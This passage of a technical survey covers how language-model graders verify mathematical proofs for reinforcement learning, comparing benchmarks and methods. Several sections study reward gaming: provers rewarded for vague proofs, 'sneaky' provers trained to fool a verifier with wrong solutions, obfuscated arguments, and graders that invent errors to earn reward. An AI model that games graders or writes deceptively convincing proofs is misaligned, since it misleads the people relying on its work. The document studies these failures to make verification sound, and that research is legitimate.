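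The theorem does not address whether the checks are correct. The link to accuracy rests on an empirical observation, often called context rot, that language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. The theorem also assumes that someone has already faithfully rewritten the proof in short modules. On Hard2Verify, as the proofs got longer, the rewritten modules stayed about the same size.

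In that benchmark, the method caught an error in a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. The proof establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, which does not follow, because S could contain 1 and −2. The rewrite put the earlier result next to the lemma that misused it, and the grader detected the difference.

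### Results of the rewriting method

The Hard2Verify experiment compared Pseudo-Formalization with a baseline that made a single call with the benchmark's own step-label prompt. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, each had found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

For whole-proof verdicts, Pseudo-Formalization rejected a much larger share of the flawed solutions, but its precision (the share of rejected solutions that were flawed) was not consistently higher. Because 158 of the 200 solutions are flawed, a grader that rejected all 200 would have a precision of 79%. Precision is therefore a poor measure of how many correct proofs the method rejects. The paper's claim that the method is better at every level of precision holds for individual steps but not for whole-proof verdicts, on which a reward would normally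 depend.

ArxivMathGradingBench tests graders on much longer proofs. It contains 100 mathematics papers posted between 2023 and 2025, each with a later revision note that names a corrected lemma, theorem or proposition. These notes give 109 known errors. The grader reads the whole paper and lists the locations of suspected errors. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Pseudo-Formalization found more of them and reported fewer locations that matched no known error. Its advantage held for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers.

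Some of the unmatched reports may be real errors that the papers' authors never noticed or mentioned. The benchmark also contains no papers known to be correct, so it can't measure false rejection. A report counts as a match if it gives the right location, even if its explanation of the error is wrong.

FirstProofGradingBench is stricter about reasons and requires a grader to quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it. It uses AI-written proofs from the second batch of FirstProof, whose problems came from mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each proof, and the benchmark keeps 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen are flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total, and three are correct.

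In a single run with GPT-5.5, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of these errors and the baseline found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Their precision was almost the same (77% and 76%). Repeating the checks raised Pseudo-Formalization's share to 71% but barely helped the baseline. GPT-5.5 also condensed the referees' reports into the list of errors and decided whether each objection matched one, so a weakness in the model could affect the labels and the scoring as well as the grading. The benchmark has only three correct proofs, so it provides almost no evidence about false rejection.

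### What the splitting contributes

The ablations on Hard2Verify show that much of the benefit comes from the stages around the splitting. All the ablations used GPT-5.4 mini and scored individual steps.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| No faithfulness check | Slightly worse than the full system, at about three-quarters of the cost |
| One call reads the rewritten proof and labels all the original steps | Better than the baseline, worse than the full system |
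| No review by the calibrator | Worse than the baseline |
| One call per original step, with the whole solution visible | Higher precision than the baseline, but misses many more errors per run |
| One call per original step, with only the problem visible | Worse than the previous variant in both precision and recall |

The second row shows that rewriting the proof helps even if the grader reads it all at once. Checking the modules separately helps further.

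Splitting the original proof into its written steps worked much less well than splitting it into modules, although it used about as many calls (solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 modules). With the whole solution visible, the step-by-step grader needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many incorrect steps as the baseline found in one call. So the extra calls alone do not explain the full system's success.

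Differences in scoring may explain why this seems to conflict with the test by Mahdavi and colleagues, in which judging each highlighted step made gpt-oss-120b reject many more correct proofs. That test scored whole proofs, so a single false alarm was enough for a rejection. Hard2Verify counts steps that rest on an earlier mistake as incorrect, and a grader that focuses on one step at a time may approve them.

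When the grader received only the problem and one step, it could not detect such dependence and had no access to what earlier steps had established. After four runs, neither its precision nor its recall exceeded 73%. A module avoids part of this problem because it states the premises and earlier conclusions that its proof needs.

Without the calibrator, the system counted every objection to a module as an error in the original proof and did worse than the baseline. The calibrator filters these objections, but it also grades every original step again and can add errors that the module checks missed. None of the ablations gave the baseline a second review of this kind, so some of the improvement may come from grading the proof twice.

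### When the rewrite changes the proof

A grader that checks a rewritten proof can reach the wrong verdict on the original. The rewriting model might repair step 3 of the bounded-sequence proof by adding a premise that the number of terms between members of the subsequence stays bounded, which would make the module correct. The error should then reappear where the proof uses the module, because nothing establishes the new premise. But a model that silently added the premise might also supply a justification for it. The rewrite can also create errors, for instance by dropping an assumption stated several paragraphs earlier in the original.

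The rewriting prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instructs the model to make no repairs and as few changes as possible. A separate call compares each module with the original proof and sends unfaithful ones back. The paper does not report how often this check misses changes, though removing it did little harm. The paper also suggests training provers to write their proofs as modules, which would remove the need for translation.

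FaithSieve, by Wang and colleagues, also has a model break written steps into smaller ones without repairing them. Two experts compared 50 proofs with their decompositions and concluded that the first error had survived in 43. In the other seven, even a perfect check of the parts could have given the wrong answer about the original proof.

FaithSieve adds formal evidence to its checks of the parts. It picks out suspicious inferences, translates each into Lean, and tries to prove or refute the statement. A model first scores whether the Lean statement matches the original inference, and the result counts only if the score is high enough. With GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad-style proofs, the system lowered false rejection from 22% to 9%, while false acceptance stayed at 4%. On 200 university-level proofs, false rejection fell from 17% to 7%, but the number of flawed proofs accepted rose from 4 to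 6 of 70. On the olympiad set, the share of proofs with exactly the right answer, either "correct" or the right first error, rose from 72% to 81%, compared with 73% for splitting and local review without Lean. The formal evidence therefore helped mainly by clearing correct proofs and locating errors. However, the matching test is unreliable. Experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 that did not match the original inference, 13 of which had passed the test.

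### Writing out every step in full

Sun's agent, the grader described earlier that must justify every step it passes, keeps the author's steps but writes a longer derivation of each step's conclusion. It sorts what each derivation uses into three lists: facts from the proof itself, results from outside the proof, and routine background such as arithmetic. It can look up sources for the outside results online.

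If a step contains several inferences, the agent can divide it further. When the agent flags a possible flaw, it receives another prompt to reconsider. It reopens the step if the objection concerns only wording or a standard convention.

One of the flawed FirstProof proofs shows why the list of outside results matters. The proof relies on a k-sheeted covering, a map under which each point of one space corresponds to k points of another. It uses the rule that a certain version of the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a space's shape, is always k times as large for the covering space. This rule is false in the generality the proof needs. When a model wrote out the step in full, it substituted k = 2 into the rule and reached the desired conclusion. But the rule also went on the list of outside results, where the agent would have to prove it or find a source. All the simpler graders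 in the study accepted this proof.

Sun ran two more baselines on the same 21 proofs. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones, all averaged over three trials.

| Grader | Invalid proofs accepted (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Codex 5.4, full agent | 0 | 3.0 |

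The third row is an ablation in which the model judged one sentence at a time without the lists or the record of open steps. This version classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, as many as the full agent, so judging sentences separately accounts for the entire gain in accuracy over Codex's whole-proof verdict. The full agent made one fewer false acceptance and one more false rejection than the ablation. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for training, but the evidence for it is only one proof in each direction.

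The paper is inconsistent about how badly its baselines did. The introduction says that the whole-proof baseline caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, which matches the table above to within rounding, but the discussion of results says that the baselines "entirely failed to detect embedded flawed statements". The version listed for the ICML 2026 conference, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, has a more cautious abstract. It says that the ablation "suggests", rather than "demonstrates", that the method's main components are indispensable, and it omits the other version's claim that whole-proof prompting consistently fails. Even the cautious wording is hard to reconcile with the sentence-by-sentence result.

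A perfect score on 10 invalid proofs is also compatible with a substantial false acceptance rate. A grader that accepts 26% of such proofs would still reject all 10 about 5% of the time. The agent gave the same verdicts in all three trials, but the trials used the same proofs, so they don't make the sample larger.

The false rejections came from missing background knowledge. Two involved the convention about diagonal entries described earlier. In the third, the agent objected that a group might not be linear (representable by matrices), although specialists in that area take for granted that it is. The agent accepted the proof after Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's original conditions. Giving a grader the conventions of the field may prevent some false rejections without relaxing its standard.

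### Certifying an answer or declining

A system can also limit its errors by declining to judge some cases. Theoria does this both for proofs and for questions with a definite answer.

A solver first proposes an answer. Another model then rewrites the reasoning as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. For example, a computation can turn 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but the argument can divide by an unknown quantity only after an earlier step shows that the quantity isn't zero. The format is meant to expose any hidden assumption as an unjustified change.

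A separate call judges each step with a prompt written for the kind of justification the step uses. If the call flags a problem, a filter can discard pedantic objections, and another stage can add a standard convention as an explicit assumption. The system then tries to repair any remaining problem and does not certify the answer if the repair fails.

*Theoria* reports a test on 185 expert-level questions, mostly mathematics, from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic benchmark. It compares its system with a holistic judge, Claude Opus, that was allowed to abstain.

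| | Answers certified | Wrong answers certified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 185 | 30 | 16.2% |
| Holistic judge that may abstain | 148 | 14 | 9.5% |
| Theoria | 105 | 9 | 8.6% |

Theoria passed five fewer wrong answers than the judge, but it certified 43 fewer answers. Most of the difference comes from certifying fewer answers, since about 10 of 105 certified answers would have been wrong at the judge's error rate. In another comparison, two holistic judges gave each answer a confidence score, and the researchers kept each judge's top 105. Only 8 of the first judge's answers and 7 of the second's were wrong.

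The counts are also somewhat uncertain because the answer key has disputed entries. Four models reviewed Theoria's nine errors and agreed that one was a clear mistake, favoured Theoria's answer in two cases, and could not settle the other six. The holistic judge's errors did not get the same review.

However, Theoria and the holistic judges made different mistakes. A majority vote of Theoria and two such judges certified 109 answers, of which 7 were wrong. This combination had slightly better coverage and accuracy than Theoria alone.

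A second experiment in *Theoria* is closer to proof grading and gives better evidence for the step-by-step format. A model wrote 95 arguments in mathematics, the sciences and other fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 then judged each argument both as a whole and in Theoria's format, with web search available in both cases.

| Planted error | Caught by holistic judge | Caught in Theoria's format |
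|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise (32) | 20 | 29 |
| Invented citation (20) | 18 | 20 |
| Arithmetic (20) | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem (14) | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning (9) | 9 | 9 |

The format let through 5 of the 95 flawed arguments, compared with 16 for the holistic judge. Nearly all of the improvement was on hidden premises, where the paper's theory predicts it. The theory also predicts no improvement on arithmetic and misapplied theorems, but the holistic judge already caught 32 of those 34 errors, so there was little room to improve. The paper does not report how many of the 15 sound control arguments each method rejected, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater strictness.

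### The cost of certification with open models

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, November 2026) tested Theoria with smaller open models. The strongest configuration used Qwen3-14B as solver and judge and gpt-oss-20b to rewrite the reasoning. On 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, it raised accuracy from 56% to 88% but certified only 35% of attempts. On competition problems from AIME 2025, it raised accuracy from 49% to 95% but certified only 19 answers in 90 attempts.

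Voting, a much simpler method, did nearly as well as Theoria. The solver answered each GPQA question eight times, using about as many output tokens as Theoria, and the researchers kept an answer only if all eight agreed. This also covered 35% of questions, and 83% of the kept answers were correct. Theoria's advantage of about 5 percentage points had a 95% interval from −8 to +19, so the study does not establish a difference. With 30 answers per question and a similar agreement rule, voting reached 93% accuracy on 41% of questions, using about 1.6 times as many total tokens as Theoria.

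Voting on final answers does not apply to proofs of a given statement. A holistic grader with the same token budget would be the more useful control for proof grading, but Gupta and colleagues did not test one.

Many of the cases that Theoria declined were never judged. In the strongest GPQA configuration, 112 of the 195 uncertified attempts ended because the program stalled or failed in some other way. In a separate diagnostic run with Qwen3-14B, 67 of the 88 completed questions never reached a judge. In 52 of these, the model could not put the reasoning into a valid format, and in the other 15 it rejected the solution while trying to rewrite it. Such a refusal is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was sound. If training treated it as a failing grade, the prover would lose reward for the rewriting model's mistakes.

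The answers the system certified were less often correct when they depended on a convention it had added. Of these, 40 of 51 were correct, compared with 52 of the 54 certified without an added convention. The two groups contain different questions, so the conventions may not have caused the extra errors, but a certificate that depends on one deserves less trust.

The figures so far concern only final answers. To assess the arguments, Gupta and colleagues gave all 105 GPQA chains that Theoria had certified to a stronger OpenAI model, without the answer key. The model accepted 71 chains. Of the 92 chains with correct answers, it rejected the arguments in 25.

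The stronger model rejected 34 arguments. It marked a step as incorrect in 14 of them and a necessary step as unsupported in the other 20. No human experts checked these rejections, and the model received a shortened version of each argument, so some of the objections may be mistaken. Smaller open models accepted about 89% to 94% of the same arguments but hardly agreed on which ones to reject.

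## Vague arguments that leave no single step to flag

In 20 of the arguments that Theoria had certified, a stronger model found a necessary step that lacked support, but no incorrect step. A grader that must name an invalid step to reject an argument can easily pass one like this, because every sentence in it may be true. Reinforcement learning would then reward the prover for being vague, though only training experiments can show whether provers become vaguer as a result.

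### A true claim with a missing reason

Take the claim that every increasing sequence of real numbers with an upper bound has a limit, where "increasing" means that no term is smaller than the one before it. Suppose a prover offers this proof: *an increasing bounded sequence cannot pass its bound, so it must settle at a limit.*

Both halves of the sentence are true of the real numbers, so a grader who looks for a counterexample will not find one. For the earlier claim about bounded sequences, the grader could use sin(√n).

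We can see the fault by applying the same argument to the rational numbers. Truncating the decimal expansion of √2 after more and more digits gives 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on. These terms are rational, increase, and never pass 2. If the argument were valid, the sequence would have a rational limit, but its limit is √2, which is irrational. The argument uses only order and boundedness, which the rationals also have, so it can't prove the claim for the reals.

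The proof leaves out completeness, the property that any nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Let L be the least upper bound of the terms. For any ε > 0, L − ε is too small to be an upper bound, so some term exceeds it. All later terms are at least as large as that one and none exceeds L, so they all lie within ε of L. This argument is a full proof, and it fails for the rationals because the truncations of √2 have no rational least upper bound.

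The output for the original sentence depends on the question that the grader is trying to answer.

| Format | Grader looks for a false statement | Grader requires support for every inference |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic verdict | Correct | Incorrect (or 0 or 0.5 on the three-level scale) |
| Index of the first error | No error | 1, the only step |
| Label for every step | correct | incorrect |
| Quoted passage with reason | No finding | "so it must settle at a limit": justification gap, since the same reasoning fails for rational numbers |

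The two columns correspond to the exhibit-a-flaw and justify-every-step rules. Every format allows the grader to raise the objection, but none requires it. The formats differ in how precisely the objection locates the gap. An index of 1 covers both a true premise and the gap, while the quotation isolates the word "so", where the gap occurs.

Whether a vague sentence is a flaw depends on the problem. In a proof about an infinite series, a mathematician can write that the partial sums are increasing and bounded and therefore converge, because readers know the monotone convergence theorem and don't expect a proof of it. In a proof of that theorem, the same sentence assumes nearly everything the proof has to show. Any remedy for vagueness has to account for this difference, because a rule that rejects the sentence in the second proof may also reject it in the first.

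### Six ways to fail without a false sentence

The table lists the main kinds. Its examples of an unsupported assertion, circularity and a different statement come from the error categories that Kong and colleagues defined for AdvancedMathBench.

| Kind | Example | Where an objection could go |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | The proof treats positive x and negative x, then concludes for all x | The conclusion |
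| Unsupported assertion | An invariant subspace "clearly" splits into its intersections with the eigenspaces | The assertion |
| Unnamed authority | "By a standard argument, the bound is uniform" | The appeal |
| Circularity | The proof uses the absence of cycles to establish a property that is equivalent to it | Two steps taken together |
| Different statement | The problem concerns large x in both directions, and the proof covers only large positive x | The restated problem or the conclusion |
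| Dense step | One paragraph defines a map, shows that it is one-to-one and counts its image | The whole paragraph |

In most of these arguments, the grader can flag a specific step once it is told that it may object to missing support. Circular arguments are harder to flag. Suppose step 2 uses a fact "shown below" and step 7 proves that fact from a consequence of step 2. A grader that takes the earlier steps as given will approve step 7. The dependency graph in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* exposes the loop, provided that the rewriting model correctly records which modules use which.

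A proof of a different statement can pass a step-by-step check, since each step may be valid. For research-level proofs, the same paper therefore added a separate call before the main verification to compare the statement in the proof with the assigned problem. Similarly, one of the prompts that Naik and colleagues used in their final vote has the grader write down what the problem requires, then what the proof shows, and then look for differences, including missing cases and arguments that cover only special cases.

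*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a related difficulty, the obfuscated argument, which does contain a false statement, but one that nobody can efficiently find. For example, an argument might try to show that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible divisors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and asserting that each range contains no divisor. A fast primality test shows that the number is composite, so some assertion must be false. To identify it, the grader would have to find a factor, and no known method is practical for large enough numbers.

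If the number has exactly one prime factor below its square root, and that factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges, each assertion has a 99.9999% chance of being true. A grader that scored the steps separately would pass them all. Even if it multiplied the million probabilities together, it would give the argument a 37% chance of being correct, when it is certainly wrong. A holistic grader that ran the primality test would reject it at once. In a case like this, requiring a grader to name the bad step keeps it from rejecting a flawed argument. The example is artificial, and ordinary vague proofs are usually easier to expose, but it shows that a grader can determine that a proof is wrong without being able to locate the error.

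### Graders that supply the missing argument

A grader can read "so it must settle at a limit", fill in the justification from the monotone convergence theorem, and continue without flagging the step. Naik and colleagues found that this happens in practice when they examined flawed olympiad proofs that gpt-oss-120b had accepted under an open-ended prompt. They describe two typical failures. In one, the grader repeated the proof's invalid reasoning and approved it. In the other, the grader invented the central justification missing from an incomplete case analysis. They report that both failures were common in all the models they studied.

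Graders can be charitable about errors as well as omissions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) discusses a solution to a problem about people and cupcakes that relies on Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching every member of one group with a different member of another. The solution defined the wrong graph, so applying the theorem to it was meaningless. One grading gave the solution a 6, which required assuming that the student silently corrected the definition partway through. The text does not support that assumption. The ordinary gradings of this solution clustered tightly, so a majority vote would not have removed the bias.

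Pandit and colleagues found gaps of both kinds among the Hard2Verify steps that the open model Seed-OSS-36B approved. In one, mentioned earlier, a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input. The annotators objected that two expressions that agree at one point, as x and x² do at x = 1, need not have the same coefficients.

The other is a missing branch in a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is divisible by n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. Write α as m + β, with m a whole number and 0 ≤ β < 1. Testing n = 2 and n = 3 leaves two possibilities besides the even integers themselves:

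- m is odd and β is at least 2/3;
- m is even and β lies strictly between 0 and 1/3.

The solution dealt only with the first. The annotators marked the step as incomplete and also objected that it appealed to Weyl's equidistribution theorem without specifying the estimate or the choice of n. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. Both objections are about something missing, so a grader that checks only for false statements is unlikely to raise either.

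Even a grader dedicated to checking completeness can accept proofs with missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used such a checker to filter solutions and compared its decisions with GPT-5.4's. The two disagreed on 17 solutions, and manual inspection showed that the checker was wrong on 13. In 10 of those, it accepted a solution that omitted an important step. In the other 3, it was too strict, twice because an argument reused an analogous pattern without spelling out the analogy. The checker may have accepted more than 10 incomplete solutions, since the comparison can't reveal omissions that both models missed.

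A program that may use only stated premises can't fill gaps in this way. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on logic puzzles whose text includes all the rules. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the proofs directly, with a reference, it agreed with human annotators on 71% of whole proofs. The best direct judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 84%. Agreement rose to 95% when the same DeepSeek model only translated the steps into formal logic and a solver, Prover9, checked whether each followed from the premises it cited. The method suits puzzles because they are supposed to leave nothing unstated. Ordinary mathematics relies on much shared background, and a solver without it would reject almost every normal proof.

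### Turning gap-filling into a test

The "Proof Repair" prompt, found in the prompt search by Naik and colleagues, makes use of this weakness by having the grader act as an editor. For each step, the grader works out what would have to change if the step were wrong, and it rejects the proof if it can name specific changes the proof needs. In the example with the incomplete case analysis, this prompt led gpt-oss-120b to identify the gap it had previously filled in itself.

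The same approach should work on the monotone sequence example. A grader that would otherwise fill in completeness without mentioning it now has to write the repair "add that the terms have a least upper bound", which identifies the flaw.

Naik and colleagues say the prompt makes the grader reject a proof that needs nontrivial fixes. The prompt's wording is stricter, since a proof passes only if it "needs no repairs". A correct proof could fail because of a typo or a short calculation left to the reader. To reject only proofs that need substantial repairs, the prompt would need to include that threshold, and the grader would have to judge whether an omission is a routine detail or a missing argument.

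The researchers chose the final set of prompts for accepting correct proofs as well as catching errors, and it does not include the repair prompt. It does include a milder version, in which the grader lists every claim, picks out the suspicious ones and decides whether each problem is fatal or minor. A gap that anyone could trivially fill counts as minor. This seems the better design for a reward, because the grader has to report how serious each gap is without failing the proof for every possible improvement.

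### Which defects graders miss

In 2026, Kong and colleagues took the flawed VerifierBench proofs that two graders had accepted and sorted them by the defect each grader missed. The graders were GPT-5.5 at its highest effort and the smaller open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

| Missed defect | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 (46%) | 100 (40%) |
| Incomplete argument | 14 (13%) | 45 (18%) |
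| Misread problem | 11 (10%) | 33 (13%) |
| Circular reasoning | 3 (3%) | 6 (2%) |
| Computational error | 15 (13%) | 32 (13%) |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 (10%) | 14 (6%) |
| False mathematical claim | 5 (4%) | 14 (6%) |
| Other | 2 (2%) | 7 (3%) |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

An unjustified leap is an intermediate conclusion that needs a proof but lacks an adequate one. Together with incomplete arguments, misread problems and circular reasoning, unjustified leaps account for 71% of GPT-5.5's misses and 73% of the smaller model's. False claims and miscalculations, which are the easiest errors to point to, account for 18% of each model's misses.

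These are shares of the misses, so they do not measure how often a grader misses a leap when a proof contains one. If nearly half of the flawed proofs contain a leap, a 46% share would mean that leaps are no harder to catch than other errors.

Comparing the two graders avoids part of this problem because they read the same proofs. GPT-5.5 missed 55% fewer flawed proofs than the smaller model overall. It missed 49% fewer leaps, compared with 69% fewer incomplete arguments, 67% fewer misread problems and 64% fewer false claims. A stronger grader therefore catches many more leaps, but the improvement is somewhat smaller than for most other defects.

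The improvement came with more false rejections, 95 for GPT-5.5 compared with 17 for the smaller model. A grader strict enough to catch a leap in reasoning can also reject a proof that only leaves out routine steps. Kong and colleagues give the example of a valid stability argument that a grader rejected because the argument used a standard linear approximation without repeating the derivation.

Hard2Verify is of little use for testing graders on dense steps, because Pandit and colleagues removed solutions that consisted of a few long steps. This was sensible for a benchmark that scores individual steps, but it leaves graders largely untested on the style of proof where the index of the first error is least informative, and a prover in training can adopt that style.

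### Counting a gap as an error

The most direct remedy is to fail a proof for inadequate support. The rules in use vary in strictness. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* includes the rule that "any skipped steps or vague statements should be punished". The rules in *BrokenMath* (2025) allow a proof to skip a step that follows without much reasoning, but severely penalise calling a step trivial when it isn't, or omitting heavy algebra even if the proof outlines the method.

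The second approach is closer to how mathematicians read, but it leaves a lot to the grader's judgement. Many readers would find it obvious that a bounded increasing sequence converges. Huang and Yang acknowledge that minor justification gaps "may not even be well defined", because some readers see a gap where others see a concise argument.

A rule that is too strict penalizes concise proofs heavily. In the comparison by Mahdavi and colleagues, the strict prompt more than tripled gpt-oss-120b's false rejections. A single gap can also affect how a grader judges later steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a geometry solution with a valid coordinate approach and one mislabelled point. The grader treated all the later relations between angles and lines as unproved, so the solution lost most of its credit over a small slip.

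Judging severity separately, as the validator of Nie and colleagues does, reduces this problem. With gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify, their system rejected 84.7% of flawed solutions while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. A vote on whole solutions with the same model rejected 69.2% of flawed solutions under the same limit. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the solutions they tested on, so both figures are somewhat inflated.

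Even when Nie and colleagues let the system reject 10% of correct solutions, it caught only 84.7% of the flawed ones. They attribute this ceiling to the first stage, which proposes the errors. For the remaining 15% or so, that stage apparently proposed nothing that the validator would confirm, so tolerating more false rejections could not help. They do not classify these solutions. Some may contain plain mistakes that the first stage missed, but a vague argument would produce the same result.

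### Quoting the claim that lacks support

A grader can make an objection specific by quoting the vague passage, even if the passage contains no false statement. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system in which a model checks its own written solution this way, and prints a sample report. In one finding, the model quotes a sentence that dismisses two lines as "a simple induction", then explains that the induction is only sketched and the required properties remain unproved. A reader can check this complaint without going through the rest of the solution.

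Experts' objections seem to fit this format too. In the benchmark built from referee reports on FirstProof, each of the 24 errors comes with an exact excerpt from the proof. One excerpt states that a relation turns into its reverse, and the objection is that the proof asserts this "without calculation or argument". The excerpts suggest that most gaps have at least one sentence that depends on the missing argument, although GPT-5.5 picked them from the reports and the referees might have chosen different words.

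The format is hard to apply to flaws that involve the whole proof. To report a missing case, the grader has to quote the conclusion that is too broad. To report circularity, the grader needs two quotations, and to report a proof of a different statement, the grader has to quote the problem as well as the proof.

Asking a grader for quotations need not make it stricter or raise false rejections, but prompts that ask for them often demand rigour too. One of Naik and colleagues' error-finding prompts tells the grader to quote a few sentences at a time, pretend not to know much mathematics and not fill gaps. Graders using the prompts in that set rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, and no published comparison separates the effect of quoting from the effect of the stricter standard. The report in *Discover and Prove* also lists an indexing mismatch, which it describes as not affecting the argument.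 If any finding is enough to fail a proof, even a minor one like this would cause a rejection.

### Splitting coarse steps and leaving some open

A dense paragraph is easier to judge in pieces. If a grader splits the monotone argument at the word "so", the second piece is the claim that the sequence has a limit, supported only by the first piece. Sun's agent and Pseudo-Formalization both split proofs this way, but the Pseudo-Formal format does not guarantee it, since a model could put an entire complex proof into one module. Pseudo-Formalization therefore defines a good Pseudo-Formal proof as one with short modules that each rely on few others.

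Splitting a proof into pieces doesn't help a grader notice a case that the proof never mentions, and the evidence is mixed on whether it increases false rejections. Judging every step separately tripled false rejections in the test by Mahdavi and colleagues but reduced them in Sun's much smaller one. Some false rejections may occur partly because a piece can look unjustified when its support is elsewhere in the proof. Nie and colleagues give this as their reason for showing the grader the full solution at every level of the split.

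Graders can also be pushed to call every step either right or wrong, which a third status, like "open" in Sun's system, addresses. Later steps that depend on an open one count as only conditionally closed. For a human reader, marking a step open is more honest than inventing an error and more useful than approving the step without comment.

However, the monotone sentence exposes a loophole in the rule that lets the agent accept an outside result if it can cite a precise source. The agent could cite any analysis textbook for the theorem that bounded increasing sequences converge, but it would then be using the claim to prove itself. The agent also needs a rule against citing the statement under proof or an equivalent one.

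Even with the extra status, Sun's system rejects a concise proof if its open steps stay unresolved. Treating open steps more leniently would not have saved the two valid proofs about diagonal entries, because the agent had marked a step in each as flawed. In training, one could leave unresolved proofs out of the update instead of giving them a reward of 0, but this would avoid penalizing vague proofs as well as correct but terse ones.

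### Asking the prover for a checkable proof

The remaining option is to change the proofs, and the easiest way is to instruct the prover. Kong and colleagues warn provers in their prompt that the judge will assume they cannot explain whatever they leave unexplained. They also forbid skipped computations, allow only well-known theorems and encourage provers to admit when they are unsure of a step. Strict grading is easier to defend after such instructions, because a prover that leaves a gap has ignored them. The same grader would still be too harsh on concise proofs written by people, or by models that never saw the prompt.

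Training can go further than instructions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with grade-school mathematics at OpenAI. They found that training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. Their alternative is a game in repeated rounds with three roles:

- a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct;
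- a "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts;
- a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time limits got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so a style that passes the verifier does not guarantee an honest argument.

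The game requires knowing which solutions are correct, because each player's goal depends on it. In grade-school problems, the final answer largely shows whether a solution is correct. A written proof has no such answer, so a version for proofs would need expert labels or another grader, and that grader could also miss vague arguments, which is the flaw the game is supposed to fix.

Writing for a weak verifier can also lower the prover's accuracy, a drop that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form. In the experiments, training was stable and solutions became more legible without a loss of accuracy. The paper assesses legibility qualitatively and leaves measurement with human readers to future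 work.

Spelling out every routine step of a proof lowers false rejections only if the grader reads the extra detail correctly. A longer proof gives a step-level grader more places to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate stayed at 2% per step, expanding a correct 10-step proof to 20 steps would lower its chance of passing from 82% to 67%. The shorter steps may well be easier to judge, but the rate would have to fall to about 1% to keep the chance of passing at 82%.

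A translator can also lead the grader to judge the translator's proof instead of the prover's. If the translator receives the monotone sentence and returns the argument with the least upper bound, the grader should accept the result. Rewarding the prover for that acceptance would reinforce the vague sentence, even though the translator supplied the essential argument.

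## Training experiments with step-level and error-finding rewards

Researchers have published several experiments on training graders to find errors, but much less on what happens when a prover is then trained on those graders' verdicts.

### Rewarding a grader for real errors

A grader that earns its reward only by matching the expert's score can invent an error in a flawed proof and still earn everything, as explained earlier. Shao and colleagues, who identified this flaw while building DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), corrected it with a second trained model, the meta-verifier. Experts first rated the grader's reports 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and the grader's reward became a product:

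R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 otherwise. R_score is the original reward for matching the expert's score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. If a grader rejects the bounded-sequence proof for a misuse of Bolzano–Weierstrass that isn't in the proof, and the meta-verifier detects this mistake, the grader now gets zero reward.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier that rated the reports had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise may come from the grader learning its preferences. The grader gave better reasons for its scores, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Better reasons help a prover that revises its proofs using the report but do little for one rewarded only by the score.

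The meta-verifier checks the issues a grader reports, not the ones it missed. Only the expert's score penalises the grader for missing an issue, and in the last two rounds of training Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The grader reads each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If it confirms no reported problem, the procedure labels the proof fully correct. The procedure discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

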